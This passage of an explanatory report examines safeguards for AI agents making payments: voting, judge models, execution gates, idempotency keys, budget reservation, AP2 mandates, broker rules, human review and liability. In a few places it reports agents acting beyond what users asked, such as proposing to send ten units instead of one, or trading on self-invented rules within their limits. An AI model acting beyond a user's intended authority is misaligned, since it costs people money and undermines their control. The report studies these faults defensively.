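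The shares are high partly because Zhu and colleagues include correct calculations that used the wrong inputs or formula. Excluding cases where this was the only fault lowers the shares to between 54% and 72%. Each agent also answered every question only once. It could make at most six searches, so some errors came from evidence it never found.

The checking program made mistakes as well. An early version passed only 70.8% of Claude's figures as referring to the right thing. After Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 kinds of fault in it, the rate rose to 93.8% with no change to Claude's answers. A financial analyst's review of the final version suggested that about one in five failures on this check were still false alarms, and about one in 20 passes were wrong. A company should therefore test its validator on hand-checked answers before relying on its results.

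### Voting on each step

Some steps, such as reading the amount on a scanned invoice, have no independent record to check against. One remedy is to have a model do the same step several times and take the most common answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in a system called MAKER, which they tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

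MAKER splits the task into single moves. Each call to the model contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the new position. It sees no other history, so it isn't exposed to a long record of its own mistakes. The software keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is correct with probability

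p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose p is 0.999:

| Required lead, k | Error rate per move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Almost zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a lead of three votes, MAKER solved the puzzle without a single error.

Meyerson and colleagues' system also discarded any answer that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens. The model was wrong on about 0.1% of moves when its answers were short, but on about 10% when they exceeded roughly 700 tokens. Bad formatting was also often a sign of confused reasoning. When the researchers used a program that repaired malformed answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves. A strict schema could hide the same warning sign, because it forces even a confused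 answer into a valid format.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each position has one correct move under the given strategy, so software can count votes by looking for exact matches. Reading an invoice amount is similar, but explaining why a payment is late is different because two good explanations may share hardly any words. The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the task, so the result doesn't show that a model could do either. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle without a model. Code can also do arithmetic, so a company should use it for that and save voting for steps that code can't do.

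Voting also works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Suppose the supplier's terms call for the exchange rate on the payment date, but the model uses the invoice date 60% of the time. It is right 40% of the time on a single try, but only 23% of the time if voting continues until one answer leads by three.

In the puzzle, the mistakes were mostly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. Errors in reading documents, such as misreading a German number format, are more likely to recur on every try. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, which may help if the wording caused the mistake, but not if the model doesn't know the German convention.

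### Models that check themselves or others

A company can also ask an agent to review its own work, which costs little and needs no outside records. Some evidence supports this. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) analysed 1,152 records of 24 agents building financial models and found that self-checking was among the habits most closely linked to finishing the task and passing basic validity tests. This is only a correlation, and better agents may both check more and make fewer mistakes.

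*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding which part of a multi-agent system had caused a failure. The systems tested included a trading system with 12 agents. In one method, each agent reviewed its own work and then voted privately. In the other, a single outside model read the whole record. The agents' votes were more accurate in all nine combinations of model and test, by up to 50 percentage points.

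The advantage came from the agents working independently. When they read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to agree on a culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them question one another didn't recover the lost accuracy. A company that uses several agents to review a payment should therefore collect their verdicts separately. However, the agents in the experiment were locating a known failure, which is easier than noticing that a payment is wrong when the bank has reported success.

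Agents also don't always act on the errors they find. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested agents on an archive of scanned financial records. In 30 of the failed replies, the agent's own check pointed to the right answer, but the agent still reported the figure printed in the document. Similarly, the terminal agents described earlier repaired only about half of the mistakes they detected. Software can catch these cases by holding the payment whenever the agent's check and its final figure disagree.

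The evidence on separate judges is mixed too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on open-ended tasks. But in *FinVerify*'s test on agent answers, the judge accepted 63% of the wrong ones. On the questions about a text and table, it rejected 72% of the wrong numerical answers but also 69% of the right ones, so it barely distinguished between them. A stronger model with access to the filed records might do much better, but Guan and colleagues did not test one.

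A model judge is most useful for questions that fixed rules can't settle, such as whether the description of an expense fits its category. When an answer fails a check that relies on a model's opinion, FinVerify abstains instead of rejecting the answer. A payment system could likewise refer a payment to a person for review if the judge flags the expense category, without letting the judge's approval override a mismatch between the amount and the invoice.

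## Software that decides whether an action may execute

Checking a figure protects money only if the payment can't go ahead without passing the check. An execution gate is the only component that can release an action, and it does so only if fixed conditions hold. It can ensure that the bank receives exactly the payment the software approved, and only once. But it can't check whether the company wanted that payment unless someone has written a rule that covers the case.

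### From proposal to payment

Most designs have the same stages. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, describe a version for financial firms:

1. The model proposes an action by filling in a form with separate fields for the payee, amount, account and so on. The proposal itself can't move money.
2. Software tests the proposal against fixed rules and current records.
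3. If it passes, the software issues an authorization that works once, expires soon and covers only that exact action.
4. An adapter, the program that connects to the bank or exchange, checks the authorization and executes the action.
5. Software compares the result with the proposal and keeps any difference open until someone resolves it.

The authorization contains a hash, a short code that software calculates from the whole proposal. Changing even one digit of the proposal changes the code. The adapter recalculates the code from the payment it is about to send, and blocks the payment if the two codes differ.

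For the first Weber Pumpen invoice, the model might propose paying $13,184.92 to vendor V-2047 under the reference WP-1183. The rules could then work like this:

| What the rule tests | Records it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Vendor database | V-2047 is an approved vendor, and the account number matches the one on file |
| Amount | Invoice, its terms and the day's exchange rate | 12,400.00 × 1.0850, less 2%, is $13,184.92 |
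| Earlier payment | Ledger and bank records | Nobody has paid this invoice yet |
| Limit | Payment policy | The amount is below $20,000 |
| Balance | The bank's current figure, less any money already set aside | $18,000 is available |
| Freshness | The time of each record | The rate is today's and the balance is a few seconds old |

The software sets aside $13,184.92 and issues an authorization valid for, say, five minutes. The adapter sends the payment. When the bank confirms it, software posts the ledger entry and later matches the entry to the bank statement.

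If the model had swapped two digits and proposed $13,148.92, the amount rule would have rejected the payment. If a fault had changed the amount after the tests, the hashes would have differed.

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes wallet software that processes blockchain payments in similar stages. The software reads the balance directly from the blockchain because faster indexes of the same data can be out of date. If the balance is too low, it rejects the payment instead of sending whatever the account can cover, since nobody approved the smaller amount.

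### When the reply goes missing

Suppose the adapter sends the Weber payment and gets no reply. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may still be processing it, or the bank may have paid but its reply was lost. The company can't tell which of these happened. If the agent assumes the payment failed and sends it again, Weber Pumpen could receive a total of $26,369.84.

Yin documents a case from 30 April 2026 in which an agent was supposed to exchange 200 USDT, a dollar-backed token, for bitcoin every day. The wallet software reported that the exchange had failed, although it had gone through. The agent tried again, and a second exchange went through three minutes after the first, so the agent spent 400 USDT instead of 200.

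The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier attached to a request so that a retry cannot execute it twice:

1. Before sending the payment, the company's software creates a key for it and saves the key.
2. The bank receives the request, makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
3. The reply gets lost, so the software sends the same request again with the same key.
4. The bank finds the key in its records and returns the stored result without paying again.

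Software should create the key that identifies a payment (the idempotency key), because a model might write a new one when it retries the request, and the bank would then treat the retry as a new payment. The software also has to save the key before sending the request, or a crash could erase it. If the same key arrives with a different amount, the bank should reject the request.

The bank must also look up and record the key in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrive together, the bank could find the key unused for both. Fatmi (2026) tested this in an execution gate called Faramesh by sending a million copies of one request through 64 parallel processes. The gate never executed the action twice. The test ran on a single computer, so it doesn't cover replies lost between a company and its bank.

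Faramesh detects duplicates by hashing each action's contents. This could block genuine payments, because a company may owe a supplier $500 twice. Including the invoice number in the action would give the two payments different hashes.

Keys may also expire. Yin's system keeps a record of each incoming request for only 30 seconds. Yin added this protection after an outside service received an error message for a request that had worked, and repeated the request eight seconds later. The system would still treat a repeat after a minute as a new request.

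Without a working key, the software has to find out what happened to the first payment before it tries again. Yin's wallet software looks for the transaction for up to 12 seconds and, if it doesn't find it, reports the outcome as uncertain rather than failed. Under a separate rule, the agent may not retry until it has confirmed that the first attempt had no effect. The agent can still pay twice if the first request is only slow, because a payment missing from the bank's records when the agent checks may appear later.

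### Several agents and one account

Idempotency keys don't stop two different payments from overspending a shared budget. Suppose one agent is about to pay the first Weber invoice, for $13,184.92, while another is about to pay the second, for $13,525.12. Both agents read a balance of $18,000 and both payments pass the balance rule, but together the payments total $26,710.04.

Reserving the money before paying solves this problem. The software checks the available amount and reduces it in a single step, so the first agent's reservation leaves $4,815.08 and the second agent has to wait. Giving each agent a fixed share in advance would also prevent overspending, but with $9,000 each, neither could pay its invoice.

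It is harder to decide when to release a reservation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a coordinator may make two payments and assigns one each to agents A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the software assumes that A has failed and gives its allowance to B.
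4. B makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget for two.

A longer timeout makes this less likely but can't rule it out. In Zhu and Wang's design, the money therefore stays reserved until the software receives confirmation of the payment, or proof that the payment did not happen and never can. Such proof requires the receiving system to refuse the old request if it arrives late. If neither is available, the software can permanently write off that part of the budget. As a result, money may stay unavailable for a long time even though the payment never happened.

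Zhu and Wang prove that this design keeps spending within the budget if every payment passes through the gate, stored records survive crashes, and the gate can cap each charge. They also used programs to search the possible orders of events in small versions of the system, and they crashed test processes on purpose. Their checks detected the timeout fault when they added it. They did not test the design with live models or real payment services.

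### Checking again at the moment of payment

A check can also fail because something changes between the check and the payment. Gong and colleagues compared three designs on 48 invented cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Eight cases were valid actions and 36 were ones the software should refuse. In the other four, the payment went through but the service it paid for never arrived.

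| Design | Wrong actions accepted | Valid actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No independent check | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Check in the software that runs the agent | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Separate gate with a single-use authorization | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The second design stopped actions with amounts over the limit, forbidden assets, expired permissions or missing approvals. It missed out-of-date policies, reused approvals, and changes to the recipient or payment route after the check. Some of the 36 cases imitate deliberate attacks, but most could also happen by accident.

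These counts follow from the designs, because Gong and colleagues used no language model and each design either had a mechanism against a particular fault or did not. The test confirms that their code works as intended, but it can't show how often a real agent would need the gate. Eight valid cases are also too few to estimate how often the gate would block a valid payment.

The four cases in which the service was not delivered show why the last stage matters. The first two designs marked all four as complete once the payment had gone out. The separate gate kept them open, as a company would want when it has paid for something it hasn't received.

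*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on approvals that go out of date. Its system, SAGE-Fin, rechecks the conditions when the adapter uses an approval. Suppose a manager approves the $13,184.92 payment in the evening, but the rate has fallen to 1.0837 by the time the software tries to send it the next morning. The correct amount is now $13,169.12, so the approved payment would be $15.80 too high. SAGE-Fin would reject the old approval and evaluate the payment again.

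SAGE-Fin also keeps a budget reservation separate from permission to pay. In one example, an agent had reserved money to buy Apple shares, but the software rejected the trade because the evidence for it was out of date and the required risk controls were missing. If the adapter had treated the reservation as approval, the trade would have gone ahead.

Tang and colleagues wrote 616 test cases to compare two implementations of their rules, which agreed on every one. This shows that the implementations are consistent, but it doesn't show that the rules are good, because the same team wrote the rules and the expected answers. Only 29 of the cases should have been approved, so a program that rejected everything would have been right 95% of the time.

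A more informative result comes from comparing the full version with a simpler one that checked conditions only when it issued an approval. The simpler version accepted 61 of the 587 cases that the full rules reject. It also accepted all eight examples in which an approval was valid at first and then became invalid, while the full version rejected them all.

The prototype keeps no record of used approvals, so the same approval could release the same payment twice. It still needs something like an idempotency key to prevent this. One part of SAGE-Fin has run at a real digital-asset platform, but that part checks messages to customers and does not release trades. The platform's reviewers found it useful, but Tang and colleagues give no error rates.

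### The stated action and the intended one

Yin gives the clearest account of what a gate can guarantee. The gate is wallet software that shows the user a proposed action, with its source, destination and amount. Yin proves that the software then either executes exactly that action, exactly once, or does nothing. The proof assumes that the code is correct, nothing can bypass it, the signing keys are safe and the blockchain data is accurate.

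The gate doesn't check whether the proposed action matches the request. Yin argues that no software at this level can decide that, but the gate reduces the question to a short comparison between the action and the request. A person can quickly see that "pay $1,352,512.00 to Weber Pumpen" is not what they asked for.

When an agent works alone, nobody compares the action it proposes with what the user asked for. The software checks only whether the agent has permission for that kind of action. In Yin's example, a user asks an agent to send one unit and the agent proposes sending ten. If the agent has permission to make transfers, the software sends ten, exactly as proposed and only once. A limit on the amount could stop such a transfer.

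Some requests are too vague to identify a single action. "Move my stables somewhere safer" leaves open which dollar-backed tokens to move, where to move them, and what "safer" means. The agent should ask the user, although a benchmark that rewards finished tasks would score a guess above a question.

### Results depend on the model

Yin also tested how much the safety rules changed agents' behaviour, using 60 requests, each written to trigger a known fault such as choosing the wrong wallet or relying on an old balance. For comparison, each model also received the same requests and tools without the preview, balance check and confirmation.

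| Model | Passed with the rules | Passed without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 86.7% | 10.0% | 76.7 points |
| Claude (version not stated) | 81.7% | 10.2% | 71.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3 points |

The rules made little difference to Gemini's score because it was already cautious. Without them, it declined to use a payment tool on 46 of the 60 requests. A developer who tested only one model could therefore conclude that the rules were essential (with Claude) or nearly useless (with Gemini). A fourth model, GPT-5 nano, was too slow to finish enough requests for a fair comparison.

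The proof applies whichever model proposes the action, but models differed in how often they attempted actions that the rules blocked. A company that changes its model could therefore see many more or many fewer blocked payments without changing a rule.

The percentages are not rates of wrong payments. In the runs without rules, the test recorded only whether the model requested a payment and never executed it, so the model couldn't reconsider after seeing a result. If the right outcome was not to pay, a refusal or a question counted as a pass, so the score rewards caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano both date from 2025.

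Yin's system has also carried out 108 real operations on eight blockchains. The examples of faults come from these operations, but there was no comparison group, so the operations can't be used to measure how many faults the rules prevented.

### What is proved, tested or only specified

The evidence for these designs varies in strength:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The wallet software does the action shown exactly once, or does nothing | Proved, if the code is correct and nothing bypasses it |
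| SAGE-Fin releases nothing without a currently valid approval of the right kind | Proved, if every action passes through it and its data sources are trustworthy |
| Spending stays within a shared budget despite crashes and lost replies | Proved under similar conditions, with searches of small versions |
| A single-use authorization stops altered and repeated payments | Tested on invented cases without a language model |
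| A gate executes a heavily duplicated request only once | Tested on one computer |
| The rules make agents behave more safely | Tested on 60 invented requests, with very different results by model |

Other designs are specifications. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol from their company, ChainIT, for bank transfers, cards and dollar-backed tokens. The protocol reserves the money and then issues a credential that the payment adapter can use only once. The same rules apply to people, since two employees can also overspend a limit if both read the same balance before paying.

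None of these studies measures how much money a gate saves in normal use. To measure that, a company would have to record the payments its gate blocked and have people decide which were wrong.

### What payment protocols bind together

A gate inside one company gives its supplier or bank no evidence of what the company approved. Payment protocols address this by having the parties sign the details. The best-known example is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is mainly for agents that shop on someone's behalf. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase in these steps:

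1. The merchant sends the agent a digitally signed checkout that sets out the purchase.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Software ties both to a hash of the signed checkout.
3. The user reviews and signs the mandates on a trusted screen that no language model controls.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the Payment Mandate before it releases them, and the merchant verifies the Checkout Mandate before it completes the sale.

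If the agent changed the price or the items after the user signed, the hash would no longer match. In the draft Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, the signature on the Checkout Mandate covers the merchant's signature as well.

A user who won't be present can sign a set of limits in advance, together with the agent's public key. The agent then signs the final purchase, and the other parties check it against the limits. AP2 requires deterministic code for this check, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

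The signatures don't show that the purchase is what the user wanted. An agent could buy the wrong pump within the signed limits, and every check would pass. The agent might also use one set of limits for several purchases. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting the limits again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this rule depends on the agent following it. To enforce it, the other parties would need a record of which limits had already been used.

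AP2 also doesn't establish which agent is acting. Eco, which sells payment services, describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a complement to AP2 because it signs the agent's identity into web requests. According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, Mastercard and American Express were among AP2's more than 60 partners when Google announced the protocol in September 2025.

A card network can be an AP2 partner without using the protocol. AP2 gives card networks a role in checking Payment Mandates, but no network appears to have announced that it checks them for live payments. PayPal describes how this could work under an earlier version of AP2. The mandate would be sent with the card authorization so that the network and the card issuer would know an agent was involved, and the network would process the payment as usual.

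Visa and Mastercard also joined about two dozen companies in August 2026 to standardise authorization for agents' purchases, as Adams (2026) reports in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) describes a shared method of identifying agents, announced in September, that lets each company keep its own risk controls. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

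AP2 would be of little use for a bank transfer to Weber Pumpen because real-time bank transfers are still on its roadmap. A company that pays suppliers this way needs its own gate.

### Where the protection ends

A gate enforces a rule just as reliably when the rule is wrong. Suppose Weber's terms allow the discount for ten days after delivery, but a programmer counts from the invoice date. The gate would reject every valid discount taken more than ten days after the invoice date, and someone who knew the terms would have to notice the mistake.

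Rules can also be incomplete. If the company has returned the pumps but nobody has cancelled the invoice, the gate releases a payment that the company doesn't owe, because the payee, amount, balance and limit are all correct. DX Terminal Pro's limits had the same weakness, since agents could trade on rules they had invented as long as each trade was within the limits.

Protecting each action doesn't protect a whole sequence. Yin's proof covers one action at a time, so a plan can still stop halfway, with the tokens exchanged but not yet sent on. In accounting, a payment might go out without a ledger entry, so the rule against paying twice should use bank records as well as the ledger.

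The gate's guarantee fails if any action can bypass it. In Yin's system, a small programming fault allowed this. The wallet software was supposed to wait for a confirmation, which another program sent as either true or false. Sometimes "false" arrived as text, and Python treats any text that isn't empty as true, so the software accepted unconfirmed payments as confirmed.

Payments can also bypass the gate in more ordinary ways, such as through an older program that still has the bank password or an employee who pays by hand when the gate is down. Gong and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who may approve such payments and how to add them to the records afterward.

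Strict rules also block valid payments. If a gate has ten rules and each wrongly stops 0.5% of valid payments, independently of the others, the gate will stop about 4.9% of valid payments. A company with 1,000 valid payments a month would have to review about 49. In Yin's records of 87 scheduled runs, the agent completed 28, referred 28 to a person, met an error in 21 and stopped for safety in 10. Stopping was probably correct in some of the unfinished runs, but the records don't show how many.

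A blocked payment usually costs less than a wrong one, but it still has a cost. Holding the first Weber payment past the tenth day would lose the $269.08 discount. If the gate often holds payments, employees may start paying urgent invoices by hand, bypassing the gate.

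## Mandatory limits, human approval and compensation

Most companies can choose whether to put an execution gate between an agent and their money, but the law requires brokers that trade on US exchanges to check orders before they reach the market, whether a person, a conventional program or an agent produced them. These checks still let some wrong actions through. The outcome then depends on whether a person notices and who has to cover the loss.

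### Checks that brokers must run

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. They must have controls reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
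- orders with a price or size outside set limits, either singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders that would break other regulations

Suppose a broker limits a customer to $1 million in total and $150,000 per order. If the customer's agent keeps buying different shares for $100,000 each, the first ten orders can go through, but the broker's software has to reject the eleventh. The software would still accept any of the first ten if it were for shares in the wrong company.

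The broker has to control these checks, so a customer can't replace them with limits in its own agent. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception. A broker may hand over specific regulatory checks by contract, but only to a customer that is also a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. The broker with market access still keeps overall responsibility, according to Mondaq.

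### How conventional software lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a fault in ordinary trading software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a series of small mistakes:

1. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
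2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled the customer's order. Nobody tested the function again.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server. Power Peg started up and kept sending orders, because it no longer knew when to stop.

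The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and the same error then began on those servers.

Repeatability made the damage worse, because the faulty server mishandled every order that carried the setting.

The market access rule was already in force and Knight had some controls, but most of them checked orders before they entered the router, so they couldn't catch orders that the router created. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account went over it. The SEC found that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A payment system could do the equivalent by comparing the total about to go to the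 bank with the total the company has approved.

The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

### What regulators say about agents

FINRA, which supervises US brokers, added a section on agents to its annual guidance in December 2025. That guidance, the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". An execution gate can enforce the actual scope, but it can't enforce intended limits that nobody has written down.

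FINRA reminded firms that its existing rules apply to any technology, but it set no new limits for agents. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, record its actions and restrict what it can do, and where to involve a person.

In its next report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA now also warns that agents can compound hallucinated errors, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). Its suggested safeguards include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. A firm that followed the last suggestion could have an agent prepare a payment but not send it. Yet some firms are already exploring agents that execute trades, according to *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official.

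The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for agentic AI in November 2026. Its main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). Firms must work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation. Regulatory responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). More detailed rules may follow, since the FCA said in October that it planned a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026).

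### What a human reviewer needs to see

Human approval helps only if the reviewer can tell that something is wrong. Suppose an agent swaps two digits in the first Weber Pumpen payment, and the screen asks, "Pay $13,148.92 to Weber Pumpen?" The amount looks reasonable, and the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. More information makes more errors visible:

| What the screen shows | What the reviewer could catch |
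|---|---|
| Payee and amount | An implausible amount, such as $1,352,512.00 |
| The invoice as well | A payment for the wrong invoice |
| The exchange rate, the discount and the amount software calculated from them | The $36.00 difference from the correct $13,184.92 |
| The account number in the payment next to the one on file | A payment to the wrong account |

As with any other check, the information has to come from independent records, not from a summary that the agent writes.

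If software can show the reviewer a $36 difference, it can also block the payment on its own. The reviewer adds more by knowing things no rule covers, such as that the company has returned the pumps.

People at Knight had several chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw on the main risk screen that a large position was building up. But the screen gave no automatic warning and didn't show the limits, so they had to know them from memory. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

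Human sign-off can be unreliable too. The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the broker's controls comply with the rule. Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice that the wording differed from what the rule required.

None of this evidence shows how often human reviewers approve a wrong payment, so it gives a company no figure for their c, the share of errors that a checker catches. FINRA suggests human review without giving an error rate, and Knight is a single case about trading.

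It could measure c by adding wrong payments to the review queue and making sure the gate can't release them. If reviewers caught 80 out of 100, the true rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. The share of correct decisions would be a misleading measure, because if 1% of payments are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time. Recording how long reviewers spend on each payment would help to reveal this.

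### Who pays for an agent's mistake

When an authorized agent sends the wrong amount, the bank has usually carried out the instructions it received correctly. A US consumer's ability to get the money back from the bank depends largely on whether the transfer counts as unauthorized under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E. *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors* defines an unauthorized transfer as one started by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority and with no benefit to the consumer.

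*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, argues that if a consumer tells an agent to send $50 and it sends $500, the law presumes the transfer is authorized because the consumer gave the agent the means to pay. The consumer would then bear the loss unless they had told the bank that the agent no longer had permission, or the bank had broken its own security procedures. Goodwin calls disputes between users and banks "largely settled" and sees more risk in disputes between users and the platforms that start payments for them.

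However, Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could greatly increase what banks owe under the same rules. CBA, the trade association for US consumer banks, says the rules have "an uncertain application to agentic payments".

Part of the uncertainty comes from the word "person". Consumers can lose their usual protection if they give a card or other means of access to another person who then exceeds the authority they were given. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* points out that an AI agent may not be a person, in which case the bank might have to refund the $450 difference. But the bank could reply that, if the agent is only software, the consumer made the transfer and it was therefore authorized. Goodwin's reading seems safer for consumers to plan around because it assumes they will not get a refund.

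These rules protect consumers' accounts, so a company that overpaid Weber Pumpen would have to rely on the supplier's goodwill, its contracts or other law. If its agent had agreed to a bad deal, the company might be able to cancel the contract because of the mistake. One condition in Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) is that either the other side knew or should have known about the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be extremely unfair. A seller could be expected to notice an offer of $1,352,512 for pumps worth $13,525, but not one that is $36 too high.

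Better transaction records don't determine who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, makes this point about Google's payment protocol, which doesn't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. Liability is also unresolved in the UK. Pinsent Masons quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, who lists liability for erroneous transactions among the biggest issues that agent payments raise.

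### Compensation by fixed rules

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose settling the question before the agent starts. Their Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), published in April 2026, is a set of rules for holding money and paying claims. In their example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. The user and the company that provides the agent sign an agreement that sets out the task, the deadline and a $2.00 fee.
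2. The user pays the fee into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on until the job has been assessed.
3. An underwriter, which acts as the insurer, offers cover for a premium of $0.20 and asks the provider to deposit $1.00 as collateral.
4. If both accept and the required approvals are in place, software releases the $10. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider gets the fee and its collateral back. If it failed, the user gets the fee back and can claim for the loss, up to the limit of the cover. The provider may also lose its collateral.

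If the user declines the cover or the provider refuses to deposit collateral, the job can go ahead only if a person formally accepts the whole risk.

The payout rules are fixed, but applying them depends on the evaluator's judgment. Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer would have produced a valid receipt, so an evaluator could have recognised the failure only if the agreement stated how much to send.

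Hua and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 transactions. It used no language models or real money, and the average failure rate of 15% was invented. The underwriter set its premium with this formula:

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Here p is the estimated probability of failure, M is the amount at risk, D is the collateral and λ is the underwriter's margin. For a $10,000 job with a 5% estimated probability of failure and $2,000 in collateral, the premium is $400 without a margin and $440 with a 10% margin.

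When premiums matched the expected claims, with no margin added, users bought cover for 44.6% of transactions and their losses fell by 61%, but some large claims left the underwriter $1,412 in debt. With a 10% margin, the underwriter ended with a surplus of $3,419. With a 100% margin, users bought cover for only 12.6% of transactions, and their losses fell by 24%. These reductions don't count the premiums users paid, so their overall savings were smaller.

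ARS did not make the agents more accurate. The number of failures fell by 12% to 23% only because some providers refused to deposit collateral, so their jobs never went ahead.

The results also depended on how well the underwriter judged the risk. In the most extreme case, it missed every risk and so charged nothing. It covered 82% of transactions and ended up $67,483 in debt. Users' losses fell by up to 91% when the underwriter badly underestimated the risk, but only because the simulation kept paying claims after the money had run out, which a real underwriter would not have done.

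Hua and colleagues call risk estimation the main obstacle. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of losing the whole $13,184.92 Weber payment, the fair premium without collateral is $1.32. If the chance is one in 1,000, the premium is $13.18. An underwriter would need payment records that operators have not published to tell these two risks apart.

The simulation also treats failures as independent, but agents that share a model and a prompt can fail together, as they did in DX Terminal Pro. An underwriter that covered all of them would then face their claims at once, and could run out of money even if it had estimated each agent's average risk correctly.
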